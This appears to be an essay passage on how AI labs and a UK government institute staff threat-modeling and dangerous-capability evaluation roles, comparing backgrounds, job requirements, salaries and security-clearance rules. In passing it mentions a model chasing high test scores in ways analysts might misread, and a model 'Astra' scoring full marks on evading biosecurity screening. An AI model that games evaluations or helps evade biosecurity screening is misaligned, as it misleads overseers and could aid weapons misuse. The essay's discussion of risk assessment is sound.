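Philosophy and economics are suitable qualifications for work on bioweapons and hacking because philosophers practise finding the premise on which an argument depends, and economists often have to estimate quantities from poor data. However, someone could meet Google DeepMind's minimum requirements for a lead without ever having worked in a laboratory or broken into a network. A lead without that experience would depend heavily on colleagues to notice when a step in a risk pathway was unrealistic.

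Anthropic wanted a biologist who could program. One of its sample projects was to write a detailed threat model and identify how further evaluations could resolve the model's main bottlenecks. One person would therefore do all the work from threat model to test, and could cover only one danger in this much depth.

Government pays much less than industry. At $1.35 to the pound, the institute's highest salary is about $196,000, which is below the bottom of Google DeepMind's American range. The institute's other benefits include early access to unreleased models and a pension contribution of almost 29% of base salary.

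Companies also seem to pay more for knowledge of AI than of weapons. Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* job called for a PhD in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field and at least five to eight years in weapons or explosives defence. *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) puts the pay at $245,000 to $285,000. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Takeoff Intel* job (2026) called for hands-on research experience with large models. That job involves studying AI systems that improve themselves and pays $350,000 to $850,000, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

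These jobs differ in seniority as well as subject, so the comparison is rough. Competition between employers most likely explains the difference in pay. A good machine learning researcher could work on almost any team at any AI company, while an explosives expert has fewer potential employers. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI knowledge contributes more to a threat model.

### Routes into the work

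People with a **biosecurity** background know which laboratory steps fail, which materials are hard to buy and which written instructions leave out something essential. Analysts without that knowledge have to trust what others tell them about the bottleneck. But experts can misjudge beginners, because they no longer notice the skills they use every day. For example, the researchers who planned the eight-week laboratory trial greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed.

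**Cyber operations** teaches people to look for the easiest way in. Someone who has broken into company networks for a living would probably have thought of tricking an employee into revealing a password, which the analyst in the power-grid example missed. The skill is useful beyond cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security researcher* describes cyber capabilities as common bottlenecks in scenarios involving biological and chemical harm and autonomous systems. The habit of relying on repair after the fact may carry over badly. Software companies patch flaws every week, and a defender can often restore a damaged network from a backup, but nothing comparable exists for a pandemic.

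Analysts with a background in intelligence ask who would want to carry out an attack and what they have tried before. When Anthropic advertised for an investigator of biological threats, it looked for experience in profiling hostile groups. OpenAI has a related post outside its Preparedness team, the Frontier AI Risks Lead, which pays $178,200 to $320,000. OpenAI typically wants at least five years of experience in a field such as intelligence, policy analysis or AI safety. The lead writes estimates with stated levels of confidence, looks 6 to 24 months ahead and helps run tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined crisis.

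Intelligence methods work best on people who leave traces. Analysts can study a terrorist group's members, money and history, but they have nothing to collect on a student who has never shown any interest in weapons. An AI system leaves plenty of records, but an analyst may mistake a model's attempts to get a high score for evidence of a hostile plan.

People from **machine learning research** can tell whether a low score reflects the model or how it was tested, and whether better tools would raise it. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* requires experience designing AI experiments in Python and assessing or reducing the risks of advanced models in production. These researchers are more likely to overlook the practical difficulties of physical work. For example, a model may write an excellent protocol for growing a virus, but the person following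 it may still fail by contaminating the cultures.

**Forecasting** contributes dates and probabilities, which a company needs if its safeguards take months to build. Effective Altruism describes Google DeepMind's risk assessment engineer as using forecasting and scenario planning to measure risk before and after safeguards. Good forecasters learn from their mistakes, but forecasts of catastrophe give them little to learn from. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an attack at 1% and another at 0.01%. The estimates differ a hundredfold, yet the first forecaster would expect ten years without an attack about 90% of the time and the second about 99.9% of the time. Ten years without an attack would therefore hardly show which forecaster was right, and a good record of forecasting elections would also be weak evidence that a forecaster's estimate was right.

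A **policy** background helps an analyst write rules that engineers can follow and executives will accept. But the analyst may settle for words such as "meaningful", which everyone in a meeting can agree on but which don't give testers a standard. Job titles don't reliably show who does threat modeling. Anthropic's policy manager for chemical weapons, for example, has to monitor new threats and turn knowledge of explosives into safety requirements, which is close to what OpenAI calls threat modeling.

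Anthropic also hires for threats that none of these professions fully covers. Its *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* role covers subjects from national security to social relationships, and the company wants someone who experiments quickly and has built a research programme from scratch. The role requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and pays $320,000 to $850,000. It focuses mostly on risks that grow as AI becomes part of daily life, and less on sudden catastrophe.

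### The people OpenAI chose to lead

OpenAI has twice chosen AI specialists to run its Preparedness team. Aleksander Madry came from MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning. He wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurement, as one might expect of someone trained in machine learning, although many intelligence analysts would want the same.

Dylan Scandinaro came from industry. Mint, citing his LinkedIn profile, reports that he was a product manager at Google DeepMind from September 2022 to May 2025 and worked on synthetic data for its Gemini models. He then spent about nine months as a member of the technical staff at Anthropic. He had also worked at Everyday Robots, the data-analysis software company Palantir, and Unity Technologies, which makes software for building video games.

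That list includes no career in biology or counter-terrorism, and OpenAI hadn't asked for one. It wanted the head of the team to have deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field, and experience leading technical teams or projects across several departments. It listed experience in threat modeling, biosecurity or cybersecurity as "nice to have". The salary was $555,000 plus equity, according to Rogelberg.

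A product manager's experience may be useful in that post. Product managers spend much of their time getting engineers, lawyers and sales staff to agree on a launch, and a preparedness head has to do the same, sometimes while arguing for a delay. When Sam Altman announced the appointment, he said that he and Scandinaro would work on changes across the entire company.

Two appointments are weak evidence of who writes the threat models. Konrad notes that the large AI companies already employ former government agents and counter-terrorism experts, as well as red teams, so the staff have more varied backgrounds than the heads.

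### Teaching biologists AI, or AI researchers biology

Companies look for different backgrounds when hiring for similar work. OpenAI advertised for a researcher on biological and chemical risks who would be responsible for the scientific validity of its dangerous-capability evaluations. It asked for experience in machine learning engineering or another technical field relevant to AI risk, and didn't mention a biology degree. Anthropic requires its biosecurity scientist, who also designs evaluations, to have an advanced degree in biology or significant professional experience in the field.

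OpenAI also treats subject expertise as optional for other jobs. In *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2025), it wanted demonstrated experience in deep learning and listed a background in biosecurity as only "nice to have". Konrad put the pay at more than $460,000. Knowledge of cybersecurity is likewise optional in OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, which offers $380,000 to $500,000.

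Part of the explanation is that these two jobs are mainly about building safeguards. A filter for dangerous questions is a machine learning system, so the person who builds it needs to know machine learning. That explanation is weaker for the researcher who has to keep the biological tests valid.

Labs can argue for hiring AI researchers as risk analysts because they can consult biologists when needed. OpenAI, for example, had scientists with PhDs write its questions about failed laboratory procedures. AI systems also change every few months, while the biology of a known pathogen changes slowly, so an occasional consultant may be less able to fill in for an AI researcher than for a biologist.

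The case for hiring biologists is that people outside the field often don't know what to ask. An AI researcher working alone might have reported that Astra got full marks for evading biosecurity screening, but left out the experts' doubts about the plan. Biologists can also run AI tests more easily now that AI models can write much of the code, while learning what goes wrong at a laboratory bench still takes years of practice.

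Biologists can also misread test results. A biologist who saw Astra score zero on the retired protein test could easily conclude that the model didn't understand proteins, while someone used to language models would look at how the question was worded.

Neither kind of person can do the whole job alone. A team needs someone who has done the dangerous work, or something close to it, to find the bottleneck, and someone who knows models to draw out a model's full ability. Google DeepMind looked for both kinds of knowledge when it advertised for an engineer to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It required Python and counted a higher degree in a relevant field, or experience analysing these threats, as an advantage.

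OpenAI's pairing of a generalist threat modeler with biology and cyber leads works only if those leads have practical experience in their subjects. If OpenAI hires a deep learning expert who has never worked in a laboratory as its biology lead, the pair may lack the knowledge it was meant to have. OpenAI could fill that gap with outside experts or other staff, but only if someone noticed it.

There is no established profession from which to recruit analysts of loss-of-control risk. The AI Security Institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* (2026) calls risk models for AI agents far less developed than those for cybersecurity or for chemical and biological threats. The institute was setting up a team to write risk models for agents and was willing to hire at every level from junior to principal scientist. Candidates would need to reason carefully about uncertain scenarios and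 then specify which tests would show whether a pathway was viable.

### Secret knowledge

Some of the people who know most about weapons can't discuss them freely. A former government scientist may know from classified work that a supposed bottleneck is easy to get around, but secrecy rules might stop them from writing this in a company's threat model or even hinting at it. If the scientist could give only a conclusion, such as "test the next step instead", reviewers would have to accept it without seeing the reasons.

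Governments can bring together people with security clearances. The AI Security Institute says its new team for AI agents will draw on expertise available only within government, especially from the national security community. Everyone on its chemical and biological team must pass Developed Vetting, a demanding security clearance. The institute will sponsor applicants who don't have it, but they must have lived in the UK for at least five of the past ten years.

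OpenAI's biological and chemical researcher post is open only to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. This is because the work may involve technology or technical data under American export controls, which limit who may receive information even when it isn't classified. OpenAI might therefore have to reject a British biologist with the right clearance, just as the institute's team couldn't hire an American who has never lived in Britain. Both rules shrink an already small pool of candidates.

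Hiring weapons experts also creates a risk. DIGIT quotes the technology researcher Stephanie Hare, who questions whether it is ever safe to let AI systems handle sensitive information about explosives and radiological weapons. She points out that no international treaty or other regulation covers this work. An Anthropic spokesperson defends such hiring in Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), saying that experts stress-test the company's systems and strengthen its defences before it releases a model.

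Hare's worry applies most clearly to the test materials. A set of questions about a weapon, with correct answers, is dangerous, and a company that let it into a model's training data would teach the model the very knowledge it was testing for. Experts can reduce the danger by using harmless substitutes, as the laboratory trial did with its virus, or by grading a model's answers without writing down the correct ones. Neither method removes the danger completely, but a company with no experts would have to guess whether its model's answers worked.

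In July 2026, Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse involving nuclear weapons, explosives, financial scams and other dangers. Pay was mostly in the middle to upper $200,000s. Axios observes that skilled people are moving to private companies instead of government. If they include weapons scientists with security clearances, governments will find it harder to check the companies' threat models, particularly for nuclear weapons, where much of the evidence is classified.
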